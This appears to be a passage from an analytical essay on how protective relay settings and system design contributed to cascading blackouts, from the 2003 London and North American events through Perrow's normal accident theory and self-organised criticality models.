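The statistic usually cited for this view is weaker evidence than it looks. Phadke and Thorp report that relays were involved "in one way or another" in 75 percent of major disturbances from 1984 to 1988. That wording includes relays that operated correctly, so we can't tell from the figure how many disturbances a hidden defect made worse.

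### London, August 28, 2003

Two weeks after the American blackout, a real defect cut off 476,000 customers in south London and Kent. According to the *Statement by the Gas and Electricity Markets Authority* (2004) from Ofgem, the British energy regulator, a low oil level in equipment at the Hurst substation set off an alarm at 18:10. The alarm's label was ambiguous. A control engineer took it to mean possible trouble in a transformer and began to switch the transformer out. Two of the four circuits that normally supplied the area were already out for maintenance. The switching left two substations dependent on a single circuit from Wimbledon, and at 18:20 that circuit's backup relay tripped.

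The circuit was carrying 1,460 amperes and had a rating of 4,450. The relay should have tripped at 5,100. A current transformer fed it one 1,200th of the current in the circuit, and its setting was 85 percent of its own rated current. For the 5-ampere relay on the settings sheet, that gives

0.85 × 5 × 1,200 = 5,100 amperes

In 2001, however, someone had installed a 1-ampere relay, which gives

0.85 × 1 × 1,200 = 1,020 amperes

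The contractor's test record plainly listed a 1-ampere relay. National Grid's own procedure required a check of the rating, but the contractor used a different procedure, and no signatures show that National Grid staff witnessed the tests. The circuit normally carried well under 1,000 amperes, so the mistake had no effect for more than two years. In Ofgem's *Report on Support Investigations into Recent Blackouts in London and West Midlands* (2004), the consultants PB Power found that the grid was within its security standard at the time. The correct relay would have prevented the blackout.

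This is the strongest case for the hidden-failure explanation. Comparing the relay with its settings sheet would have revealed the error, and replacing the relay would fix it. The same comparison would have found no error at Sammis-Star. Barnes and colleagues concede that a digital relay's self-tests cannot check whether its settings are valid, and that a supervisory system cannot detect that a distance relay's operating area is too large. They also trace hidden failures to the industry's preference for dependability over security, which is a choice about what relays are for.

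A week after the London failure, a relay near Birmingham tripped a transformer because nobody had disabled a function the scheme did not need. The commissioning tests had covered only the functions it needed. PB Power recommended a "loadability" test, in which engineers check that equipment can carry its full emergency rating without any relay tripping it. The London relay would have failed this test at less than a quarter of the circuit's rating. The Sammis-Star relay would probably have passed, since it tripped only when the line was loaded well above its rating.

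Phadke also looked beyond defects. After the blackout, he and Horowitz re-examined zone 3 in *Third zone revisited* (2006) and described where engineers can properly use it.

### An overload is not a short circuit

Protecting equipment is an excellent reason to trip a faulted line quickly, but a much weaker reason to trip a healthy line a second or two after it becomes overloaded. The task force estimated that the lines in Ohio and Michigan might have stayed in service for as long as 20 to 30 minutes before they sagged into something. Protecting the conductors did not require tripping the lines within seconds, though whether anyone would have used the extra time is a separate question.

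The usual reply is that a relay cannot be expected to judge the state of the grid. A heavy load and a distant short circuit can produce the same measurements, and if the relay waits 20 minutes to find out which it is, a short circuit will destroy the equipment carrying its current. Operators and planners are supposed to know about the other lines. If FirstEnergy's operators had shed load in time, the impedance at Sammis might never have entered the circle.

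This defence seems right for the relay itself, leaving aside for now how much a relay could work out from local measurements, but it is less persuasive for the setting. The engineer who chooses the reach has the line's rating, a model of the grid and plenty of time, and can calculate in advance what load will trip zone 3 at 85 percent voltage. At Argenta, the owner cut the reach by more than a third after the blackout had shown the effect of the old setting.

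For generators, the task force wanted protection tight enough to save the machine but wide enough to keep it connected for as long as possible. It described this as balancing the needs of the grid and its customers against those of individual assets. National Grid drew a similar distinction after Britain's power cut of August 9, 2019. The company found that the protection had worked as designed but still recommended reviewing whether the security standards were high enough, according to The Sunday Post's *Energy protection systems ‘worked in line with design’ during August power cut*.

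## The view that relay settings pursue the wrong objective

The task force's remark about balancing the grid against individual assets implies that a setting can be wrong even when the relay works and matches its paperwork. In *Reciprocally altruistic agents for the mitigation of cascading failures in power grids*, Hines and Talukdar (2009) make a similar point about local controllers in general. They contrast slow central controllers, such as human operators, with fast local ones, such as relays, which sometimes "do not, or cannot, make decisions that align well with global goals." Their example is the distance relay, which reduces risk at one location by interrupting fault current. Its trips can also spread a cascade, which increases the risk to the whole grid.

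Hines, Balasubramaniam and Cotilla Sanchez (2009) write in *Cascading failures in power grids* that relays do exactly what their designers intended, "but they are designed to be rather selfish."

### Local and system objectives

A relay's local objective is the purpose its rule serves at its own location. For zone 3, that purpose is to clear short circuits that other relays have missed. The system objective is what the people responsible for the whole grid want. Hines (2007), in *A Decentralized Approach to Reducing the Social Costs of Cascading Failures*, defines it as the value of the service the grid provides minus the cost of providing it. Fuel costs matter little in an emergency, so Hines and Talukdar then count the cost of emergency measures, such as cutting off customers, plus the risk of further outages.

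No single organisation pursues this objective for a whole grid. According to Hines, the eastern North American grid has more than 100 control areas and more than 100,000 substations in the United States alone. Hines also accepts that a profit-seeking company may have other aims, and leaves it to policymakers to write rules that align those aims with this objective.

Engineers had good reasons to build relays that use only local measurements. Hines and colleagues write that gathering measurements and estimating the state of the network can take tens of seconds or minutes, even on a grid with fairly advanced computing. A short circuit must be cleared long before that. In *Cyber-Physical Vulnerability Analysis*, Hasan, Chhokra and colleagues (2017) also write that local information allows fast fault isolation, and add that locally optimal solutions may not improve the stability of the whole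 system.

### The costs behind a threshold

A short calculation shows how a sensible local rule and a sensible system rule can disagree. A relay picks up when its measurement first meets the preset condition. Suppose the apparent impedance enters zone 3 and stays there for the whole delay. Let p be the probability that the cause is a real fault that no other relay has cleared. Let C_miss be the cost of leaving such a fault connected, and C_false the cost of tripping a healthy line. Tripping is the better choice when

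p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

Solving for p gives the threshold above which the relay should trip:

p* = C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

The traditional preference for dependability treats a missed fault as worse than a needless trip. If a missed fault is 50 times as bad, the relay should trip whenever the probability of a fault exceeds 1/51, or about 0.02. It should therefore trip even if 49 out of 50 such pickups are false alarms.

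If the grid is under stress and a needless trip would start a cascade that costs 500 units, the threshold rises to 500/550, or about 0.91. When p is 0.1, tripping is the better choice under the first set of costs, because its expected cost is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, compared with 0.1 × 50 = 5 for leaving the line connected. Under the second set, the expected cost of tripping rises to 0.9 × 500 = 450, so leaving the line connected is better.

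All these costs are invented. A missed fault may also cost more on a stressed grid, because it could set off the same cascade and wreck equipment as well, for a total of 550. The threshold is then about 0.48, so the line should still stay connected at p = 0.1. Tripping at that probability would be right only if a missed fault cost more than nine times as much as a needless trip.

The figure of 500 is the hardest to defend. Talukdar, Apt and colleagues point out in *Cascading Failures*, published three months after the 2003 blackout, that a slightly lower threshold on a single protective device can completely change the course of a cascade. An engineer therefore can't look up the cost of one needless trip. But if a missed fault costs 50 units and p is 0.1, the decision changes once a needless trip costs more than about 5.6 units, so the engineer needs to know only that the cost is well above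 1.

### Costs that fall on other people

An owner can arrive at the low threshold by counting only its own costs. If a needless trip costs the owner 1 unit and everyone else 499, an owner that ignores the 499 will choose a setting that trips too readily, even if its measurements and calculations are correct. American Electric Power defended its relays in somewhat this way, praising the trips for keeping the blackout off its own network.

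Generators show the conflict more clearly, because the owner pays for damage to the machine while customers bear most of the losses from a blackout. In a hypothetical case, a generator that stays connected through a voltage dip has a 1 percent chance of suffering $50 million in damage, an expected loss of $500,000. If tripping costs the owner $200,000 in lost sales and restarting, the owner is better off tripping. But if tripping also raises the chance of a $5 billion blackout by one in a thousand, it costs everyone else an expected $5 million, ten times the expected damage to the machine.

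Staying connected still carries a risk for the owner. If all 508 of the generating units that shut down in 2003 had stayed connected at those odds, about five would have been damaged, costing about $250 million. That is a small part of the blackout's cost, but the blackout might have happened even if the units had stayed connected, and a damaged machine can take years to replace.

Some generator trips involve no conflict. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force thought every generator should have protection against a short circuit in its windings, a loss of its magnetic field, and falling out of step. A machine in any of these states is of little use to the grid. The setting still matters, because loss-of-field protection can also operate during a power swing that the machine would have survived. Fourteen units reported tripping on loss-of-field protection.

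The conflict arises when a healthy unit trips because of conditions outside the plant. About a minute after the Sammis-Star line opened, four of the five 48 MW turbines at Handsome Lake in western Pennsylvania tripped on low voltage. They were in the regional spinning reserve market, which pays generators to stand ready in case the grid suddenly needs power. The loss was small compared with what followed, but the units disconnected in the kind of emergency the reserve is meant for.

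A paper by Hines, Liao and colleagues (2005) makes the stronger claim that existing practice always favours equipment over service when the two conflict. Their example is the 2003 blackout, which cost billions of dollars but did negligible damage to equipment. The claim is too strong, since some operators already let lines run well above their emergency ratings for 15 minutes. The example is also ambiguous, because a defender of the relays could say that the damage was negligible because they tripped. The task force's estimate that the lines might have lasted another 20 to 30 minutes counts against that reply for the lines, but no comparable estimate exists for the generators.

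### A fixed setting on a changing grid

A setting can go wrong even if the engineer has counted everyone's costs, because p can change. Suppose 20 pickups at a relay outlast its delay over many years of ordinary operation, and a stuck breaker at the next station caused 19 of them. Then p is 0.95, and the engineer is right to have the relay trip every time.

On a stressed afternoon, heavy load can hold the apparent impedance inside the circle on one line after another, while stuck breakers remain rare. If only one lasting pickup in 500 now comes from a real fault, p is 0.002, which is below the 0.02 threshold calculated from the owner's costs alone. Even an owner who cared only about their own line should want it to stay connected, but the relay trips because its setting still reflects the old value of p.

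| Probability of a real fault | Owner's costs only (threshold 0.02) | Costs to everyone on a stressed grid (threshold 0.91) | Fixed zone 3 setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Trip | Trip | Trips |
| 0.1 | Trip | Stay connected | Trips |
| 0.002 | Stay connected | Stay connected | Trips |

In the middle row, the owner has left out costs that fall on other people. The setting in the bottom row is out of date and would be wrong no matter who bore the costs.

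The record of August 14 gives a very rough idea of the real value of p. The task force individually describes seven trips on zone 3, or on zone 2 in the same role, and only the one on the Galion-Ohio Central-Muskingum line came amid short circuits. This would put p at no more than about 0.14 for that afternoon. Seven trips in one cascade are a poor sample and leave out any relay that picked up and reset in time. Still, the figure is far from what an engineer would assume when planning for stuck breakers.

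The blackout of November 9, 1965, which affected 30 million people, began with an outdated or badly chosen limit of this kind. Five 230 kV lines carried power north from a generating plant in Ontario toward Toronto. A backup relay set to trip at 375 MW disconnected one of them when the load exceeded that limit. Its power shifted to the other four lines, which tripped one after another within 2.5 seconds. The task force lists among the causes that the operating staff did not know the relay's set point. Without that information, they could not have known to keep the load below 375 MW.

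Automatic schemes that act on a whole region can have the same weakness. Hines and Talukdar's *Reciprocally Altruistic Agents for the Mitigation of Cascading Failures*, a conference version of the altruistic-agents paper, notes that the predetermined actions in many special protection schemes can sometimes make a blackout larger. New Brunswick's scheme followed such a fixed rule when it needlessly disconnected generators in 2003. Its designers had the whole system in mind, so a broader objective does not by itself prevent the error.

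### When separate decisions add up to a good one

Local control often works well, and Hines and Talukdar set out the condition under which it works perfectly. They place an agent at every substation. An agent here is a program that reads the voltages and currents at its own location and controls the generators and customers there. Each agent i has control settings u_i, measured conditions x_i and a local cost f_i. The system objective is to minimise the sum

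f_1(u_1, x_1) + f_2(u_2, x_2) + … + f_n(u_n, x_n)

while keeping every voltage and current within its limits.

In the simplest method, each agent minimises its own f_i and assumes some value for conditions elsewhere. This gives the best result for the whole system if, at the optimum, no agent's decision affects any other's. The paper compares this to a perfect market, in which everyone knows the prices and no one is large enough to change them.

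A grid can come close to this condition and then move away from it. Take two parallel lines, each with a limit of 1,000 MVA and each carrying 400. If a relay opens one, the other carries 800, which is within its limit, so no one has to act. If each line carries 700, the same trip pushes the other to 1,400. The power shifts almost instantly because circuit laws determine how current divides among the available paths. The relay applies the same rule in both cases, but in the second its trip overloads the neighbouring line.

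Hines and Talukdar consider several ways to make up for this. All agents could accept common limits, as drivers accept a speed limit, but how well these limits work depends on how well people choose them. NERC's rule that relay settings must not restrict a line's loading is one such limit. Agents could also exchange provisional plans until the plans agree, but this may take too long in an emergency.

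At the other extreme, which the paper calls perfect altruism, every agent could send all its information to every other agent and solve the problem for the whole grid. This would give the best possible result, but n agents would have to exchange n(n − 1) messages in each round, or 89,700 for 300 agents. Every agent would also need enough computing power to solve the entire problem.

Their proposal lies in between. Agent a adds to its own cost the costs of a limited set of neighbours, R_a, and minimises

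f_a(u_a, x_a) + the sum of f_b(u_b, x_b) for every neighbour b in R_a

They call this reciprocal altruism, a term from biology. Vampire bats that have fed share food with bats that have not, and can expect the same in return. The comparison is loose because the programs do not track favours or withhold help from an uncooperative neighbour. Each program's calculation includes its neighbours' costs because its designers put them there.

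### The experiment on a 300-bus grid

About once a second, each agent takes measurements and exchanges them with other agents up to r lines away. It also sends any measurement outside its limits to agents up to ten lines away. If it finds a problem, it plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again from new measurements. It can cut off customers, reduce generation or change a generator's voltage.

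This gives the agents choices that the cost threshold leaves out, since a relay can only open its breaker or leave it closed. In an illustrative run with a single central controller, Hines and Talukdar removed seven lines from the model, which would have caused an almost total blackout. The controller prevented it by cutting 100 MW of load, or 0.43 percent of demand. When it could not adjust generator voltages, it had to cut 164 MW.

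In the West Coast blackout of July 2, 1996, the western grid held for 23 seconds in what the task force calls a precarious balance, until a 230 kV line between Montana and Idaho tripped on zone 3. The grid then split into five islands, and two million people lost power. Similar conditions arose the next day, but an operator manually disconnected load as the voltage around Boise began to collapse, and the disturbance did not spread.

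For the main test, Hines and Talukdar used a standard model with 300 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. They made ten heavily loaded versions, each able to lose any single line without exceeding a limit. They applied ten random disturbances to each version, removing 4 to 15 lines or other branches each time. Without the agents, the 100 disturbances caused an average loss of 7,593 MW, or 32.6 percent of demand.

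Hines and colleagues give the average cost of the blackouts for different neighbourhood sizes.

| Control | Average cost, as a share of the worst case |
|---|---|
| No agents | 33.0% |
| Agents exchanging measurements up to 1 line away | 10.0% |
| Up to 2 lines away | 9.7% |
| Up to 3 lines away | 4.3% |
| One controller with perfect knowledge of the grid | 4.1% |

Agents with a radius of three lines cut the average cost by 87 percent and performed almost as well as a controller with complete information. Agents with a larger radius exchanged more data. Hines puts the requirement on the order of 100 kilobytes per second, well within what communications networks could handle at the time. Letting agents negotiate before they acted improved the results further but required considerably more data.

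The ratios in the table are probably more reliable than the dollar figures behind them. Hines and Talukdar assigned each group of customers a random cost between $100 and $10,000 per megawatt lost, and reported an average blackout cost of $5.6 million. Dividing that by the average loss gives about $740 per megawatt, which is surprisingly low for that range.

These costs also reflect a judgement about whose power matters. In the seven-line example, the customers who lost power accounted for 0.43 percent of demand but only 0.035 percent of its value, because the controller disconnected those with the lowest assigned cost. Hines and Talukdar leave operators and regulators to set these costs. If the costs are badly set, every agent will work toward the wrong result, and sharing costs with neighbours will not correct the error.

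### What the experiment tests

The simulated relays are overcurrent relays, not distance relays. They trip when the accumulated excess of current over a limit reaches a threshold, so a moderate overload leaves the agents time to act. The model calculates a steady state at one-second steps, so it contains no power swings. In Michigan in 2003, three major lines tripped within about half a second, before such agents could have completed one round. When the calculation fails to find a solution, the model removes load and generation in blocks of 25 percent, which is a crude substitute for real load shedding. The model also uses random line limits.

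The experiment is more convincing for the slower part of a cascade. In the three minutes between the losses of Sammis-Star and East Lima-Fostoria Central, agents acting once a second would have had plenty of time to respond, provided the grid had enough load they could quickly disconnect.

It is less clear what the experiment shows about objectives. The agents try to remove an overload before a relay trips. They do not replace the relays or change their settings, and the simulated relays follow the same rule in every run. Someone who thinks the relays did their job could accept the results and say that the agents did what FirstEnergy's operators should have done. The task force's view that timely load shedding in Ohio might have prevented the blackout supports this reading.

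The results also do not separate the effect of shared goals from the effect of shared information. According to the paper's equations, each agent's calculation includes the costs of all agents up to ten lines away. Hines and Talukdar kept that distance fixed and varied only the radius within which agents regularly exchange measurements. An agent without recent data assumes that distant lines are well below their limits, so the costs of distant neighbours seldom affect its plan. The fall from 10.0 to 4.3 percent therefore seems to come mainly from better information. No run used agents that considered only their own costs.

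The 2005 paper by Hines and colleagues compared cooperating agents with independent ones on a 118-bus model. After the loss of one line, the cooperating agents removed the overload far more successfully. However, the independent agents already had overlapping objectives but did not exchange data during the emergency. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that local controllers perform poorly because they have too little information, and much weaker evidence that the cause is wrong goals set by their designers.

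A better objective would also be hard to test on a real grid. Talukdar and colleagues argue that some sensible-looking measures against blackouts could make them more frequent, and that engineers have no way to check a proposed solution on the full grid. A grid can contain more than 100,000 on-off devices, which gives about 2 to the power of 100,000 possible configurations. They recommend accepting that cascades will happen and making sure that traffic lights, water pumps and other essential services keep working. Talukdar later co-wrote the papers on altruistic agents, whose simulations cover 100 disturbances.

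### Whether a threshold is an objective

A relay compares a measurement with a number. It does not look for the best action or prefer any outcome, so it may seem mistaken to say that it has an objective, let alone a wrong one. Hines's thesis partly supports this objection. Hines writes that people often call a thermostat an agent because it turns information into decisions, but that it ranks low on cognition. Hines also cites a definition under which an intelligent agent chooses among actions according to preferences or objectives, rather than following simple rules that fix its response in advance. A relay clearly follows such rules.

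The objection is right if taken literally, and "selfish" is a metaphor. The objective belongs to the engineer who chose the setting, or to the company whose criteria the engineer applied. The relay contains only the setting that resulted from their reasoning. Machine learning differs because designers often write down a reward, and a training process searches for behaviour that scores well on it.

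A relay setting can be judged by the costs that would justify it. Tripping when p is 0.1 makes sense only for someone who thinks a needless trip costs less than one ninth as much as a missed fault. If the people responsible for the grid think a needless trip costs ten times as much as a missed fault, the setting does not serve their objective, even if no one ever wrote that objective down.

The same calculation shows why the phrase "wrong objective" can mislead. A trip at p = 0.1 may come from an engineer who ignored the cost to other people, or from one who counted every cost but believed that p was 0.95. The relay trips either way, so nobody can tell from a record of the trip which mistake the engineer made. The remedy for ignoring other people's costs is a rule or a financial reason for the owner to count them, while the remedy for an outdated estimate is better studies or a setting that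 can change with the state of the grid.

The engineer may also have made no mistake. On the few lines that need a very long zone 3 reach for backup, there may be no setting that serves the system objective well, even if the engineer fully shares it, because distant faults and heavy loads produce the same measurements. This is the "cannot" in Hines and Talukdar's phrase, and a different objective would not help. The relays at Argenta are a better example of "do not". Consumers Power, which maintained the lines there, shortened the relays' reach after the blackout, so a setting that allowed more load had been available before it.

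## Perrow: accidents built into complex, tightly coupled systems

A better setting was available at Argenta, but the sociologist Charles Perrow gives a reason to doubt that finding better settings everywhere would prevent the next cascade. In *Normal Accidents* (1984, updated in 1999), he argues that the usual way of making a system safer, adding warnings and safeguards, fails in some systems because their complexity makes accidents inevitable. He also argues that the added safeguards can create new kinds of accident.

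### How small failures combine

The theory grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Ohio University's *Book Review*, which summarises the 1984 book for students, describes four failures that took effect within thirteen seconds. Pumps in the secondary cooling system stopped. Emergency pumps started, but valves left closed after maintenance two days earlier blocked the water. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure, as it should, and then stuck open. A light on the control panel showed the valve as closed, because the light indicated only that the signal to close had been sent. The operators later cut back the emergency water injection, as they had been trained to do, and over half of the core melted.

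Perrow writes in a later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, that three of the four failures had happened before and that any one of them alone would have been easy to handle. He calls this kind of accident a system accident, or normal accident. Several failures interact in a way nobody anticipated, and for some critical period the people involved cannot understand what is happening. In a component failure accident, by contrast, one or more parts fail and the consequences follow in a sequence that designers could anticipate. Normal accidents can be very rare. He calls them normal only because the system's structure will eventually produce one.

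Two properties make a system prone to these accidents. One is interactive complexity, which means that parts can affect each other in hidden or unfamiliar ways. For example, if a chemical plant uses waste heat from one process to warm another, a fault in the first also disturbs the second. The other property is tight coupling, which means that processes cannot wait, their order is fixed and there is little slack, so a failure spreads before anyone can work out what to do.

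The two properties also call for opposite kinds of control. Perrow argues that tight coupling requires central decisions, because only people at the top can see the whole system, while complexity requires local ones, because only people close to the equipment can make sense of an odd combination of failures. Relays are subject to the same dilemma, because an engineer makes the decision in advance, away from the line, and the relay carries it out locally but cannot interpret the situation.

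### Safeguards that cause accidents

In 1966 a piece of zirconium sheet caused part of the core to melt in the Fermi reactor near Detroit. The builders had added the piece because a safety committee insisted on it, but it did not appear on the blueprints. The flowing coolant tore it loose, and it blocked the flow to part of the core.

Zone 3 is a safeguard with a similar weakness. It is there in case a breaker at the next station sticks, but on August 14, 2003, it disconnected the Sammis-Star line when no breaker had stuck. Each relay is simple and has no information about what other relays are about to do. The best argument for applying Perrow's theory to relays is that the cascade came from their joint action, which no single settings sheet describes.

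Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept Perrow's point about redundancy but call his conclusion too pessimistic. They argue that he considers only one engineering remedy, redundancy, although designers can also remove hazards, simplify a system or loosen its coupling. This is slightly unfair, since Perrow also recommends redesigning dangerous systems to be more linear and more loosely coupled. But the Argenta relays support their point, because shortening the relays' reach added no device or new interaction, though it did give up some backup coverage.

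### Where the grid belongs on the chart

Perrow sorts systems on a chart by complexity and coupling. These are some of his examples.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, power grids, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, trade schools, post offices | Universities, research firms |

Perrow classifies power grids, like dams, as tightly coupled but linear systems. When part of a dam fails, engineers can understand the failure but cannot isolate it from the rest of the structure. Accidents in such systems are mostly preventable component failures. By this classification, a cascade is a component failure accident that tight coupling has made very large, rather than a normal accident.

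The chart is only a rough guide. It also puts marine transport on the linear side, although the same entry opens by naming it among the complex, tightly coupled systems. The grid has features from both of Perrow's lists. Its lines are miles apart and each relay has a single purpose, which he counts as signs of a linear system. But operators often have to infer the grid's state from partial measurements, and each trip adds load that can cause another. He lists indirect information and feedback loops like these as signs of a complex system.

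The grid's tight coupling is less doubtful. Brown (2018) explains in *Keeping the Lights On* that supply and demand must balance from moment to moment because storing electricity is rarely economical. Brown adds that the coupling is looser when demand is low, since many generators can then substitute for one another. The grid's position on Perrow's chart therefore changes with the time of day, and a relay with a fixed setting has to work at every position.

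### Perrow on the 2003 blackout

In *The Next Catastrophe* (2007), Perrow moved the grid to the complex side, calling the system that failed in 2003 "tightly coupled, as well as interactively complex." His evidence comes mainly from the control rooms. An engineer fixed the regional coordinator's malfunctioning tool for estimating the state of the grid, then went to lunch without switching it back to automatic operation. FirstEnergy's alarm software failed separately. A backup server took over, but the software failed there too, with no indication that it had, and power lines then began to touch trees.

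The 2003 blackout resembles Three Mile Island, but it doesn't meet Perrow's earlier standard for the purest kind of system accident, in which nobody does anything seriously wrong. He blames the tree contacts on FirstEnergy's cuts to maintenance, and he had already excluded the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl because people had made large, avoidable mistakes.

In the same chapter, Perrow calls normal accidents on the grid "quite rare" and considers simple overloads from weather and demand a much likelier cause of failures. American demand rose 35 percent in the 1990s while capacity rose 18 percent, and he says nobody needs "a fancy theory" to explain large failures under those conditions. He was more struck by how reliable the grid had been before deregulation. His account of the causes of the 2003 blackout does not mention relays. Elsewhere in the chapter, he includes relays among the automatic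 devices of a decentralised design that other industries might copy.

Perrow puts much of the blame on deregulation. Utilities had built the links between their networks for emergencies, but after the reforms of the 1990s traders used them heavily to sell power over long distances. Generating companies also had little reason to produce reactive power, because it left them with less power to sell. Perrow counts 41 major outages in the first half of the 1990s and 58 in the second. This increase is weak evidence, because chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten if outages occurred independently and at a constant rate.

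Perrow also writes that the U.S.-Canada task force declined to consider whether deregulation played a part. But *The Relationship between Competitive Power Markets and Grid Reliability* (2006), by the U.S. Department of Energy and Natural Resources Canada, reports that the task force concluded restructuring was not a cause. Johnson, of the University of Glasgow, quotes a writer who compared the blackout to a Rorschach test, and finds that many of the differences between accounts of it stem from their writers' attitudes to deregulation.

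### One shared rule or many interactions

The relays could fit Perrow's theory even if the control rooms do not. The task force called the zone 2 and zone 3 relays a common mode of failure, and Perrow lists common-mode connections among the features of a complex system. In the example in Ohio University's summary, a heat exchanger serves two subsystems, so its failure disturbs both and operators face two sets of symptoms mixed together. But the relays in Ohio and Michigan shared no such part. They shared a method of choosing the reach, which anyone with access to the companies' criteria could have examined.

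A shared rule is far easier to check than a set of interactions. Suppose a region has 100 lines, each with a zone 3 relay. Finding which relays would trip on heavy load at 85 percent voltage takes 100 calculations, while finding what happens after every possible loss of three lines means studying 161,700 cases. By checking each relay, engineers would have identified those like the one at Sammis as a danger, but they would not have predicted the order of the trips or where the cascade would end.

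Engineers had already recognised the danger, which the 1965 blackout had shown. After the western outages of 1996, the Consortium for Electric Reliability Technology Solutions wrote a white paper that listed relays and relay coordination as recurring factors in North American outages. The interaction had its own heading in that earlier report, so it was hardly unanticipated. But the list also includes "unexpected circumstances", which is closer to Perrow's view.

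Other trips on August 14 fit the theory better. A protection scheme meant for idle generators disconnected running ones. Around Niagara, in an island whose boundaries nobody had chosen, load shedding, itself a safeguard, helped push the frequency so high that protection tripped five nuclear units. Predicting that combination would have taken unusual foresight, whereas the zone 3 trips needed only heavy load and low voltage on a line whose relay had a long reach.

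### The reply from high-reliability theory

Some organisations run hazardous systems for years with very few accidents. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers studied several, including aircraft carriers, air traffic control and utility grid management, and called them high-reliability organisations. In their account, leaders treat safety as a goal alongside performance, staff train constantly and learn from near misses, and lower-ranking staff can make decisions when the situation requires it. The researchers also recommend extensive redundancy, which is their most direct disagreement with Perrow.

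Dulac and colleagues reply that the organisations in these studies do not run complex, tightly coupled systems in Perrow's sense. They quote La Porte and Consolini's own description of people who work with "nearly full knowledge" of the technology. Their detailed examples are aircraft carriers in peacetime and air traffic control, which keeps aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. The objection is weaker for the grid, which has no comparable way to hold back power while someone decides what to do.

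California was a harder case after restructuring split responsibility for its electricity among many organisations. Schulman, Roe and colleagues (2004), in *High Reliability and the Management of Critical Infrastructures*, used it to study how organisations with competing goals can provide reliable service without continuous central command. Roe and Schulman followed the control room of the state's grid operator until 2006 and came to believe its reliability was in danger. Schulman (2015), in *Transitioning to Autonomy*, lists the California grid among systems that allow little trial and error.

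Skilled operators cannot help once a zone 3 timer is running, because they have at most a second or two. They could have helped earlier in the afternoon, when FirstEnergy still had time to shed load. The theory might apply even better to the offices where engineers calculate settings. A needless trip on an ordinary day does little harm, and an organisation that studies its near misses would treat it as a warning of what the same setting could do when the grid is under stress.

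Brown compares the two theories for power systems and considers their conclusions different but compatible. Normal accident theory could help engineers find the point where extra redundancy adds more complexity than it is worth, and high-reliability theory could help them see where management is at fault. Brown also asks whether "group interests" explain why relays protect equipment at the expense of the system. That phrase comes from the political scientist Scott Sagan, who found in a study of American nuclear weapons that safety often lost out to the interests of groups within and between the organisations involved.

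Self-interest may well explain how generator relays are set, since a damaged machine costs its owner far more than a blackout does. The evidence is weaker for transmission lines. Perrow notes that a massive blackout costs billions, but transmission companies and their shareholders lose income only briefly. They therefore have little reason to spend money on reliability, but they also gain little from a trip that saves no equipment, and Consumers Power shortened the relay reach at Argenta after seeing the result. Habit and an old estimate of the risk explain the original Argenta setting at least as well as self-interest does.

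### Operators, upgrades and the critical point

Investigators tend to blame operators first. Perrow thinks this suits the organisations involved, because retraining a few people is easier than redesigning the system around them. The task force's interim report of November 2003 attributed the blackout to human error. Apt and colleagues objected in *Electrical Blackouts* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2004) that blaming human error would do little to prevent the next blackout. The United States had a blackout large enough to darken half a million homes about every four months, and the frequency had hardly fallen since 1965. Operators in about 140 control centres lacked timely data, and some could not cut off customers quickly. Investigators of a 1982 blackout had already complained about how control rooms displayed data.

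Apt and colleagues agree with Perrow that complex systems will fail, but are more hopeful about limiting the damage. Their model is air traffic control, with its national standards, realistic simulators and independent accident investigators. They estimate that sensors every 10 miles along the country's transmission lines would cost about $100 million a year, roughly a tenth of the annual cost of blackouts. Like high-reliability theory, these proposals mostly help people who have minutes to act.

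Other researchers study the statistics of many blackouts together, as Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2004) do in *Complex Systems Analysis of Series of Blackouts*. In *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series of Electric Power System Blackouts*, Carreras, Newman and colleagues (2004) analysed 15 years of North American data and found that the distribution of blackout sizes has a power-law tail, so very large blackouts are much more common than they would be if failures were independent.

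Suppose, for example, that blackouts larger than 1,000 MW happen once a year. If the chance of exceeding a given size is inversely proportional to that size, which is one form of power tail, blackouts larger than 10,000 MW happen once every ten years. If the sizes instead follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1,000 MW, blackouts that large happen about once every 8,100 years.

The researchers' explanation is self-organised criticality, which physicists often illustrate with a sandpile. Grains added one at a time steepen the pile, and avalanches flatten it. The pile settles near a critical slope, where the next grain may move almost nothing or start a huge slide. In *An initial model for complex dynamics in electric power system blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2001), growing demand gradually loads the lines and growing capacity relieves them. Later versions add capacity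 where blackouts have occurred. Each upgrade lets the grid serve more load, so the margin disappears again.

According to Brown's summary, the group tested three rules for when modelled planners should strengthen a line: when it neared its limit, after it had been involved in a blackout, or when the grid could no longer survive the loss of any one element. The last rule reduced the number of small outages, but no rule was better than the others at preventing large blackouts. Making lines more reliable even raised the probability of the largest blackouts.

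Brown regards these findings as support for Perrow. They support the claim that large accidents are built into the system, but they suggest a different reason. Every grain in a sandpile follows the same simple rule. If the grid behaves like a sandpile, large blackouts can be inevitable because of the way people use up spare capacity, even when no interaction baffles the operators.

If so, changing relay settings might not solve the problem. A shorter zone 3 reach lets a line carry more load, and companies might respond by loading it more heavily. This is an inference from the models, which do not test it. The models also simplify power flow by leaving out voltage and reactive power, both of which helped to trip Sammis-Star. Carreras and colleagues say only that the data "seem consistent with" self-organised criticality, and other processes can produce a power-law tail.

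### What would count against Perrow

Perrow's theory is hard to refute because it treats accidents as both inevitable and rare. Mazur and Metcalfe compared three American grids in 2012, found no relationship between size and reliability, and concluded that the theory predicts grid performance poorly. Brown answers that their data ran only from 2007 to 2010, too short a period for events that happen decades apart. The objection is fair, but it would also rule out most of the evidence anyone could collect to test the theory. If a grid has a very large blackout once every 20 years on average, the chance of having none in a 20-year period is 37 percent. That chance falls to 5 percent only when the period is 60 years.

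Examining the mechanism of each blackout tests Perrow's theory sooner than counting blackouts does. The theory predicts that after engineers correct zone 3, the next large cascade will come from some other combination of events they had not considered, quite possibly one involving the new safeguards. If investigators kept finding mechanisms that earlier reports had already described, as they did with the zone 3 trips of 2003, that would count against the theory, because those accidents would be foreseeable and the failure would lie in not acting on the warning.

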